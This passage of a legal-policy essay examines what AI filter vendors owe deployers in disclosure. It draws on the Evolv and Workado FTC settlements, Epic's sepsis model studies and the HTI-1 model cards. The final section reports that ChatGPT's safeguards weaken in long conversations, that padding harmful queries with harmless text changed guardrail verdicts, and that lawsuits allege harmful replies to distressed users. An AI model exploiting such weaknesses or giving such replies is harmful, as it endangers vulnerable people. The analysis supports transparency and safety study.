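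Two of the seven judges in *Webb* wanted a stricter rule. Cantil-Sakauye, writing for both, argued that a supplier should have to warn the buyer unless it knew that the buyer was actually aware of the danger. Warning a direct customer is so easy that she saw no reason to let suppliers guess whether the customer already knew. She also suggested that information technology might now help suppliers find and warn people at risk further down the chain. Both points apply even more strongly to a vendor that runs its filter on its own servers.

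### How much a deployer resembles a doctor

A bank and the hardware shop might deploy the same filter. The bank might have a test team that checks the filter against 2,000 labelled harmful messages every month, while the shop might have five staff, no programmer, and a filter still on its default settings.

The bank's team understands miss rates and can measure them. If the filter misses 200 of the 2,000 messages, the team can be fairly confident that the true miss rate on similar messages is between 9% and 11%. The shop has nobody who could run such a test.

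Doctors, though, learn about drugs from medical training and journals as well as from makers, while even the bank depends on the vendor for many facts about the filter, such as when its underlying model last changed or what happens when it times out. Like Johns-Manville, the bank may understand the general danger but not know about a specific one, so the vendor should still tell it about specific gaps.

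**Individual judgment.** No deployer judges what suits each user nearly as closely as a doctor does for each patient. A filter checks each message in a fraction of a second, and nobody at the bank or the shop considers whether it suits the person typing. The bank does make decisions about groups, and might choose a stricter threshold for a chatbot that talks to customers in serious debt. This resembles the hospital's decision about which surgeons could use the robot more than a doctor's prescription.

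The shop hasn't made even that kind of decision. It is closer to the Texas clinic, where everyone received the same vaccine without a medical assessment. A vendor that hosts the filter would also have better evidence of this than Wyeth had. Wyeth knew about the clinics from common practice in the industry, while the vendor's own records show that the shop has never changed a setting. An owner may have looked at the defaults and sensibly decided to keep them, but the vendor should not assume that he did.

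The vendor's best argument is that the bank and the shop have direct contact with users. They design their own chat pages, know roughly who uses them, and can add a notice, while the vendor may not know what the chatbot is for.

But a customer using a chat window has much less contact with the shop than a patient has with a doctor. The customer with the bleach can't ask a professional whether the chatbot's advice is right for her. The law also requires doctors to tell patients about a treatment's important risks. It is less clear what a shop must tell customers about its chatbot, and the owner might worry that a frank notice would discourage them from using it.

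### Whether courts should extend the medical doctrine

The strongest argument for treating deployers like doctors is that deployers, unlike their customers, can act on the information. The hardware shop's customer could not tell from a miss rate whether the answer on her screen is safe. If the model's developer, the filter's vendor and the shop each had to warn her, she would probably read none of the warnings.

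The doctrine would also give vendors a reason to disclose more, because it protects a maker only if the maker adequately warned the intermediary. A vendor whose warning was too vague would get no protection, and under *Sterling* it could not avoid liability by blaming the deployer. A vendor that disclosed its miss rates, the gaps in its coverage and what happens during an outage would have a much better defence.

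The medical doctrine, however, covers doctors as a class, and the state licenses doctors, whereas anyone can deploy a chatbot. A rule that treated all deployers as learned would protect the vendor equally whether it sold to the five-person shop or to the bank. Tschider's argument that AI companies can reduce risks more cheaply than users also counts against such a rule. If a vendor's duty ended with an email to the shop, the vendor would have less reason to fix the filter or choose safer default settings. The shop might also be unable to afford to compensate an injured customer, while doctors usually have malpractice insurance.

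The objections seem stronger, and the industrial doctrine keeps most of the benefits of the medical one. It still lets a vendor rely on the bank, but the vendor must show that this was reasonable. It also fits Sharkey's observation that most American courts now judge warning claims by reasonableness. Adapted to guardrails, it would let a vendor leave warnings to a deployer if the vendor had disclosed the specific limits in terms the deployer could use and expected, with good reason, that the deployer would act on them or pass them on. How strong that reason had to be would depend partly on how effectively the vendor could warn end users itself.

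| Question | Bank with a test team | Five-person shop on default settings |
|---|---|---|
| What must the vendor disclose? | Miss rates by category, test conditions, outage behaviour and updates | The same facts, with the most important gaps in plain language during setup |
| Is the deployer likely to act on it? | Probably, because it has staff whose job this is | Doubtful, unless the vendor makes the action easy |
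| Can the vendor warn end users itself? | Perhaps, but the bank can write a better notice | Yes, by supplying a notice that appears in the chat by default |
| Can the vendor leave the warning to the deployer? | Usually | Not safely, if all it has done is publish documentation |

The answer could change if the bank told the vendor that it had disbanded its test team, because the vendor would then have less reason to rely on the bank. A more serious risk would also require more care. The California Supreme Court said that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may need to ask about the buyer's own warning practices. A vendor should probably ask who reads its notices if its filter guards a chatbot that gives advice about medicines, but it need not if the filter blocks swearing in a shop's product reviews.

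The vendor can also make it easier for the shop to protect its customers. During setup, it could ask what the chatbot will discuss. If the owner ticks "chemicals", the software could explain that the filter does not check for accidental bad advice, offer to block questions about mixing products, and add a notice telling customers to follow the label. The notice would stay unless the owner removed it. The vendor could also require him by contract to keep it, which is close to the option Merrill gave Wyeth of obliging the buyer to warn.

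A developer who releases a guardrail as a free download can build the same questions and notice into the default installation, but would not know whether a deployer had deleted them. Wyeth's liability depended on what it knew or had reason to know about how clinics used its vaccine. By the same reasoning, a developer who has no record of the deployers and no way to contact them should be held less responsible than a vendor that can see every customer's settings.

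## The Federal Trade Commission's case against a weapons scanner maker

A person who sues a vendor for failure to warn has to prove an injury, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US federal law against deceptive business practices, can act on a misleading advertisement alone. In November 2024 it brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI scanners meant to find weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals.

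A weapons scanner works much like a chatbot monitor. Guards respond to its alarms, and its sensitivity setting serves as the threshold. Evolv, the scanner maker, settled the FTC's case and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has decided whether they are true.

### What Evolv claimed and what the FTC alleged

Evolv's main product, Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry through it (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, without anyone having to empty their pockets or bags. Evolv also promised faster and more accurate screening than metal detectors, with fewer false alarms and 70% lower labour costs.

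The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons and sounded alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a seven-inch knife reportedly got past an Express scanner at a New York school, and an attacker used it to stab a student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's report on the FTC's court filing.

In 2023, Evolv added a more sensitive setting to its Express scanner to catch more knives. It acknowledged that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would rise, and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. In the FTC's view, these changes made Express more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

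Evolv's Express scanner might have caught more knives at one setting and ignored more laptops at another. The FTC objected that Evolv had implied customers could have both benefits at once. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, quote the agency's allegation that Evolv misled users into thinking they could "avoid the trade-offs" between tight security and a smooth entrance.

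A guardrail vendor could mislead the hardware shop in the same way. In the earlier example of one filter at several thresholds, the stricter setting catches 95% of harmful messages and the looser one wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. If the vendor advertised both figures, each would be accurate, but no setting achieves both.

### A test that Evolv called independent

Evolv also advertised a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which it called "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had not disclosed its part in the test. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences.

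Reporters had already found some of what Evolv left out of its public test report. NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* compares the 25-page report that Evolv released in 2022 with a 52-page version that it withheld. According to the longer version, the Express scanner caught most guns but only 58% of knives. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, points out that the testers also recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

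IPVM, a security research firm, cites emails and tracked changes showing that Evolv got the centre to delete an evaluator's comment from a draft. The evaluator had written that Express could not detect non-ferrous metals, such as aluminium. Knowing about that limit would have been useful to schools even without a detection rate.

A guardrail vendor can pay for a benchmark, help design it and advertise the result, but it risks a deception claim if it calls the test independent without disclosing its role.

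### The order and the rule behind it

A federal magistrate judge approved the settlement on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers any product Evolv sells. Evolv may not make misleading or unsupported claims about:

- the ability to detect weapons, or to ignore harmless items, including without people removing them from pockets or bags
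- detection accuracy and false alarm rates, including comparisons with metal detectors
- screening speed and labour costs compared with metal detectors
- testing and its results
- any other material aspect of performance, including the use of AI.

Evolv can still make claims about these subjects if they are not misleading and if, when it makes them, it has competent and reliable evidence that they are true. NBC 5 Chicago and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, incorrectly reported the restriction as a ban on any statement about these subjects.

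That condition reflects a general rule under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats an objective claim about a product as deceptive if the seller had no reasonable basis for it at the time. A vendor that guesses its filter blocks 90% of harmful messages and advertises that figure breaks this rule even if a later test confirms it, because buyers would have assumed that somebody had already measured it.

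A half-truth can also be deceptive under this law if the omitted fact would matter to buyers' decisions. Evolv's alleged silence about its role in the "independent" test is an example. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone.

The rule can protect organisations as well as individuals. Evolv's customers in this case were schools, and Ferguson calls them consumers. A small business that buys a filter because of a misleading advertisement would have a similar complaint.

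### Letting some schools out of their contracts

Evolv also had to offer cancellation to schools that had contracted for Express between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023. Schools had 60 days after receiving the offer to decide. A school that cancelled would owe nothing for the remaining term but would not get back what it had already paid.

So that schools would notice the offer, the FTC set the wording and subject line of Evolv's email and barred Evolv from including any other message. If Evolv had no sign within 20 business days that a school had opened the email, it had to send the notice by post. Guardrail vendors could do the same for urgent warnings, because a shop owner may never open an ordinary product update.

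The content of the disclosure was less useful. Evolv had to tell schools that the FTC considered some of its marketing misleading, but it did not have to tell them which weapons its Express scanner tended to miss or how often.

Schools could not use the offer if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had deployed additional ones more than 45 days after their first. The FTC presumably thought that these customers could judge the scanners for themselves, although a pilot mostly reveals false alarms rather than missed weapons. The distinction resembles the one between a bank with a test team and a five-person shop.

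All five commissioners voted for the case, but Ferguson thought the cancellation offer was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. The FTC had sued under a section of its statute that allows injunctions against present or future violations, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this section does not allow the FTC to recover money for past violations. A different section allows refunds and rescission, which means undoing a contract.

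Ferguson concluded that the offer was still an injunction. Evolv was allegedly still holding schools to contracts it had won by deception, and the order stopped it from doing so if a school wanted to leave. Rescission would also have returned each side to its position before the contract, but Evolv did not have to repay anything.

*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the rest of the case but rejected this argument. The contracts gave schools no right to cancel, so Holyoak thought the FTC was rewriting them and in effect giving schools a refund. Because Evolv agreed to the order, the two sides never argued the point in court. A guardrail vendor with multi-year subscriptions could face the same demand and might well contest it.

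### Evolv and its customers since the settlement

Evolv disagreed with the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said it was pleased that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology and that it had to pay nothing. It told NBC 5 Chicago that the inquiry concerned past marketing materials, and that it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests of the scanners.

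Few schools left Evolv, which announced that 92% of eligible customers had kept their contracts and estimated its loss at 24 scanners and $445,000 in recurring revenue (Evolv, 2025). Evolv's *Form 10-K* reports that total revenue rose by about 40% in 2025, to $145.9 million, and discloses that the company was still involved in a government investigation. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that the company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, with education among its growing markets.

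Some customers had good reasons to stay. Lawrence Fernandez, the head of security for a school district, told Cera and Koppelman that Evolv had been open with him about what the scanner might miss at some settings. He had then sent law enforcement officers through it with "every weapon imaginable". Other officials valued the scanners as a deterrent. (An affiliate of the article's publisher owned Evolv shares.)

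Still, the 92% is weak evidence about how often Express misses weapons. A school that cancelled would have needed another way to screen students, and the notice included no error rates to compare.

Customers' own records don't establish how accurate the scanners are either. Cera and Koppelman report that in Dorchester County, Maryland, Express raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. That is one weapon for every 272 alerts and a false alarm rate of about 23%. A trial on the New York subway produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4%, according to the EFF. A single advertised false alarm rate would have misled at least one of these customers. Neither set of figures includes the weapons that the scanners missed.

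### Workado's 98% and the FTC's 53%

In April 2025 the FTC brought a similar case about software. Workado sold an AI Content Detector, meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which an FTC official compared to a coin toss.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that Workado's customers mostly checked marketing text, but the model behind its detector had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. A guardrail vendor would have the same problem if it advertised a figure measured on English prompts to customers whose users write in Polish.

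In this analysis, the FTC's 53% figure applies to non-academic text written by AI. If the testers used no human writing, 53% is the share of AI text that the detector caught, and comparing it with a coin toss also requires the false alarm rate. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human text would be far better than a coin toss, which would flag half of each.

Workado settled, and the FTC gave the order final approval on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, and each violation could cost it up to $53,088. It must also describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making such a claim. Akin's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* describes a similar FTC case against IntelliVision, which allegedly claimed without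 evidence that its facial recognition had one of the highest accuracy rates. IntelliVision also settled.

The law firm Crowell & Moring advises in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about a model's training and testing.

### An "up to 88%" claim for a guardrail

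Suppose a vendor advertises that its filter blocks "up to 88%" of harmful messages, wording that Amazon uses for its own filter. The table gives hypothetical results from the vendor's only test.

| Setting | Hate speech blocked | Accidental chemical advice blocked | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 88% | 40% | 20% |
| Default | 70% | 25% | 1% |

The claim is literally true, but the strictest setting would raise 199,800 false alarms on the hardware chain's million messages. The chain would therefore probably use the default setting, which would block only a quarter of the advice the chain worries about most.

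The FTC would ask what a reasonable buyer takes the claim to mean, because the law covers implied claims as well as express ones. The vendor could argue that "up to" means a maximum and that businesses know this. The chain could reply that it expected something near 88% in ordinary use, and that the vendor's own test showed otherwise. The chain seems to have the better argument, especially because the vendor left out the false alarms that came with the 88%.

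The vendor could avoid the dispute by giving the default results for each kind of content, the false alarm rate, and a description of the test. It would also need to keep this information current. Workado's evidence must be sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quantity and quality, and by that standard a vendor could not rely for long on a test of a model it has replaced.

### A vendor that makes no claims

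This law applies to the claims sellers make, and does not by itself require a vendor that makes no performance claims to publish its error rates. Microsoft gives no miss rate for its filter, so the FTC has no figure to challenge. A competitor that publishes a miss rate has to be able to defend it.

A company can't easily sell a product without saying anything about what it does. The order against Evolv covers claims made through a product's name, and a vendor that calls its filter "ChildSafe" implies something about what it does. A vendor that advertises protection in general terms could also deceive buyers by not disclosing a serious gap.

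The hardware shop could not enforce any of this itself, because only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act. States have their own consumer protection laws, and some have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

Even Evolv does not have to publish how many weapons its scanners miss. In a 2026 brochure, Evolv acknowledges that a scanner tuned to ignore laptops may also miss certain weapons. The brochure then gives the share of people who set off the Express scanner at one school, with and without a separate X-ray machine for bags, at four of the scanner's seven sensitivity levels.

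| Sensitivity level | Express alone | Express with bags screened separately |
|---|---|---|
| D (medium) | 5% | 1% (estimate) |
| E | 27% (estimate) | 2% |
| F | 43% (estimate) | 6% |
| G (highest) | 60% (estimate) | 16% (estimate) |

The second column of percentages leaves out alerts from the X-ray machine. If 1,000 people enter the school each morning with their bags, moving from level D to level E would produce about 270 alerts instead of 50. Evolv does not say how many more knives the school would catch at level E.

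## A hospital sepsis monitor and the US rule on disclosing how such tools perform

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals can check for cases a sepsis monitor missed more easily than schools can count the weapons a scanner missed, because hospital records show which patients doctors treated for sepsis. Researchers can use those records to check whether the monitor raised an alarm in time.

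Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. It monitors patients rather than an AI system, so it is not a guardrail. But hospitals depended on Epic to tell them how well it worked, much as the hardware shop depends on its filter's vendor.

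### The 2021 test at the University of Michigan

Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

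A hospital cannot work out from an AUC how many cases it will miss or how many false alarms it will get, because both depend on the threshold. The table shows the results when the alert was set to a score of 6 or more.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model still did better than chance, catching 33% of the cases when alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18%.

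Doctors already knew about many of the 843 cases the monitor caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert could have sped up treatment for at most 7% of all the sepsis patients. Crediting the monitor with all 843 cases has the same problem as crediting a filter with requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, told the University of Michigan in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had not miscalculated, but that it and the researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which Singh considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

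A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but not when it began. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so the order could push the patient's score over the threshold at three. A test that checks only whether the score ever crossed the threshold would count this as a success, though the alert came an hour after the doctor had acted.

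Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Epic argued that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and that they had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients.

Epic's objection about the threshold is weak. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more sepsis cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63 because it is calculated across all thresholds. The objection about tuning is stronger, since a hospital that adjusts the model to its own patients may well get better results. But the hospital then needs to know before buying the model that it will have to tune it, and how the model performs without tuning.

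The sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found that the original model caught too few cases to be useful there. Random alerts would have done about as well on two other measures: the share of patients without sepsis whom the model did not flag, and the share of unflagged patients who did not have sepsis. The second measure, like accuracy, is high for almost any monitor when few patients develop the condition.

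### Staff who stop responding to alerts

At Michigan, the model flagged about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it. Staff who check many false alarms may start to ignore alerts or respond to them more slowly, which is known as alert fatigue.

One hospital system had an earlier sepsis alert, based on fixed rules, that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. Its developers had overestimated how well it performed, according to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*. The hospitals later tried a statistical model, and the team chose a threshold intended to avoid alert fatigue. The new alert caught 76% of cases, just short of the team's 80% target, but raised fewer false alarms than the team had allowed for.

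Setting a sepsis monitor to miss a few more cases can be sensible if it reduces false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cases, but gives so many false alarms that nurses follow up only half of its alerts. If they can't tell true alerts from false ones, only 40% of patients with sepsis benefit. If another monitor catches 70% of cases and nurses follow up nearly all of its alerts, nearly 70% benefit.

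A vendor that tests only the software will never see the misses caused by alert fatigue. It can still warn buyers about them by estimating how many alerts a site of a given size will get each day and what share will be false. The hardware chain's duty manager would need these estimates as much as a nurse does.

### The redesigned model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's past patients. Wong, who also led the Michigan study, tested this version with Currey and other colleagues. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it.

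Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the results supported Epic's figures well. However, their cited source for Epic's figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company in February 2025, three years after the release.

To compare the four systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases it scored.

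| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The thresholds differ most. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed well over 40% of its cases. A threshold recommended for one site can be badly wrong for another running the same product.

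MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. This is because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth, occurring in 1.8% of the visits analysed compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

The last column shows a limit that neither the AUC nor the 60% reflects. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour unless blood count results are available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there. A vendor that advertised the 60% figure without mentioning the exclusion would mislead buyers, particularly hospitals that are slow to draw blood.

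Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model is probably better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in hospital, which is harder to predict. It also did worse at the two systems made up only of large specialist hospitals, where patients were sicker and stayed longer.

The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics, so it left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

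On the same patients, the redesigned model still did better than the original at every site and threshold. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Yet Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, compared with 95 on the new version. Epic may have good technical reasons for letting its customers choose, but those using the original should at least know how much worse it performs.

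The model's results look much worse when researchers count each alert instead of each patient. Between 13% and 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. But one patient can set off many alerts during a stay, and only one alert in 21 to 35 came within the 12 hours before sepsis began. Another validation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), found an AUC of 0.86 when it counted each stay once and 0.62 when it counted every prediction. Counting every prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

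Both ways of counting are legitimate. A hospital can use the first to estimate how many patients it will find and the second to estimate how much work its nurses will have. A chatbot vendor can likewise count conversations or messages. If a monitor flags one message in a dangerous 50-message conversation, it has caught the conversation, but the flag may have come too late to help. The vendor should say which it counted and how early the alarm came.

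A guardrail vendor could use the format of the four-site table to report results for, say, a bank, a school and a shop that sells chemicals, giving the threshold, both error rates and the share of harmful messages at each. The hardware shop could then look for the deployer most like itself. A buyer unlike any of the three could see from the spread in results that it should run its own test.

### What HTI-1 made developers disclose

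In January 2024, the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued a rule, known as HTI-1, under which hospitals would get some of this information without having to ask. ONC certifies health record software, and from January 2025 its rule covered predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals used it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

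ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, traces the basic idea of the rule to a 2012 requirement that certified software cite the sources for its clinical advice. Software can do this when its advice comes from a medical guideline, but a model that has learned from patient records has no guideline to cite.

HTI-1 therefore listed 31 "source attributes", which people came to call a model card. The company that made the certified software had to show them to its users, in plain language, for each predictive tool it supplied. They covered:

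- who had developed the tool and who had paid for it
- its intended use, the patients it was for, and known risks and unsuitable uses
- the data it had learned from, including whether it used details such as race or social circumstances
- how the developer had tested it, and how accurate and fair its predictions were
- how the developer would maintain, monitor and update it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. If a hospital added another company's tool, the record software had to let staff enter the same details about it, but the software's developer did not have to find those details.

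The rule required disclosure but set no minimum accuracy. A developer with no test results from outside its own data could say that none were available. Had HTI-1 applied in 2018, Epic could have filled in a card for its original model with its AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. A busy hospital would have seen a good score, though a careful one might have noticed that the cases were identified from billing codes or that nobody outside Epic had tested the model.

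*SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, an article on the use of social information in medicine, points out that the burden of evaluating the disclosures fell on health care providers. Hospitals received evidence under HTI-1 but had to find someone who could judge it.

### Whether hospitals used the model cards

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC concluded clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. That is easy to believe, because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert needs to examine the patient, and a page about training data would not help her do it.

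But the number of clinicians who open the cards is a poor measure of their value, because the nurse can't choose another model or change the threshold. The hospital's purchasing, safety and AI committees can, and some commenters on ONC's plans argued that these committees were the cards' real readers. A committee might open a card only twice, before buying the tool and after an update, but its decision would affect every patient the tool monitors.

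There is much less evidence about the committees. The 2026 review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* collects several surveys of whether hospitals test their AI tools themselves. In one, 47% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy and 51% had no process for assessing bias. In another, 71% of the hospitals that used such tools had assessed accuracy and 57% had assessed bias. The surveys suggest that many hospitals lacked the staff or the interest to act on a vendor's disclosure, but they don't show whether anyone read one.

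If a third or more of hospitals don't check their tools, a form they have to seek out and interpret may do little for them. But a hospital that can't run its own test has only the vendor's results to go on, so it may need disclosure more. European researchers lean towards the second view. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI in clinical practice* (2026) reports that clinicians lack the time, training and manufacturer information to check AI tools, and proposes a mandatory standard document like the leaflet that comes with medicine.

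### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed withdrawing the requirement in a rule known as HTI-5. Its reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ONC originally wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

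The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. ONC removed only 14 criteria and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It backed down on many of its other proposals but still removed the model card requirement, although a large majority of the comments on that proposal opposed it. The duties to provide the 31 attributes and to manage risks end on December 28, 2026.

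The case for repeal rests partly on the cost of writing each model card and keeping it current, which ONC thought discouraged investment. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that lower barriers will bring more developers into the market and give hospitals more choice. The government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, but that covers all its changes, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed the rule without singling out the cards.

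A hospital benefits less from having more products to choose from if it can't tell which works better. HTI-1 had at least made comparison possible by standardizing the facts listed about each tool and their order.

ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of the tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the discrimination rule. A sepsis monitor that misses two thirds of cases in every group of patients might comply with that rule. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* says that the model cards were among the only federal transparency requirements for AI in health care.

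Some developers may keep publishing model cards anyway. They have already built the screens. When ONC proposed dropping a different requirement for lists of patients' implants, it predicted that developers would keep the feature because removing it would be costly and customers wanted it. But model cards are harder to maintain because they go out of date whenever the model changes, and developers with poor results have a reason to stop updating them.

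Without the rule, a hospital has to ask the vendor how the tool performs. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. A hospital may also have a legal claim to a warning of its own, as in the surgical robot case, but only after something has gone wrong. A large hospital group can probably get such contract terms from Epic, but a small rural hospital may not be able to. The hardware shop, which clicks "accept" on a filter's standard terms, has no chance to negotiate.

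The model cards did not reach nurses, which is still a warning for guardrail vendors. The shop's owner may never open a page of error rates either, which is another reason to put the most important rates beside the threshold control. Vendors can provide a link to the full results for the bank's test team.

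## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations and the lawsuits over them

OpenAI makes ChatGPT's safeguards and also runs the chatbot, so it is both vendor and deployer. It can tell users about a safeguard's limits directly, because there is no intermediary such as a hospital, school or shop.

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. That day, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). By the end of October 2026, at least ten US states had also sued OpenAI. The claims below about ChatGPT's part in anyone's death are allegations, not findings.

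### How the safeguards weaken

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people in distress towards help. Classifiers also block replies that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors.

OpenAI wrote that as a conversation gets longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

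The model itself doesn't change during a chat, though "degrade" could suggest that it does. It writes each reply in response to the conversation so far, and a long history presumably starts to outweigh what it learned in training. Similarly, guardrails changed their verdicts when She et al. added harmless passages to harmful queries.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its filter had let through content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated the content as less severe than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds but did not say how often the filter had failed.

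Users would struggle to discover on their own that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A parent who tests ChatGPT with one worrying message will probably see it recommend a hotline, just as Laaperi's smoke alarm worked when someone tested it. The weakness matters most for people who talk to ChatGPT for hours, some of whom probably do so because they are in distress.

OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average is reassuring about most teenagers but not about the heaviest users. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and 2% spent four hours, the average would still be 14.6 minutes.

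### The figures OpenAI has published since

In the August 2025 post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, then its newest model, had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, and a 25% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%.

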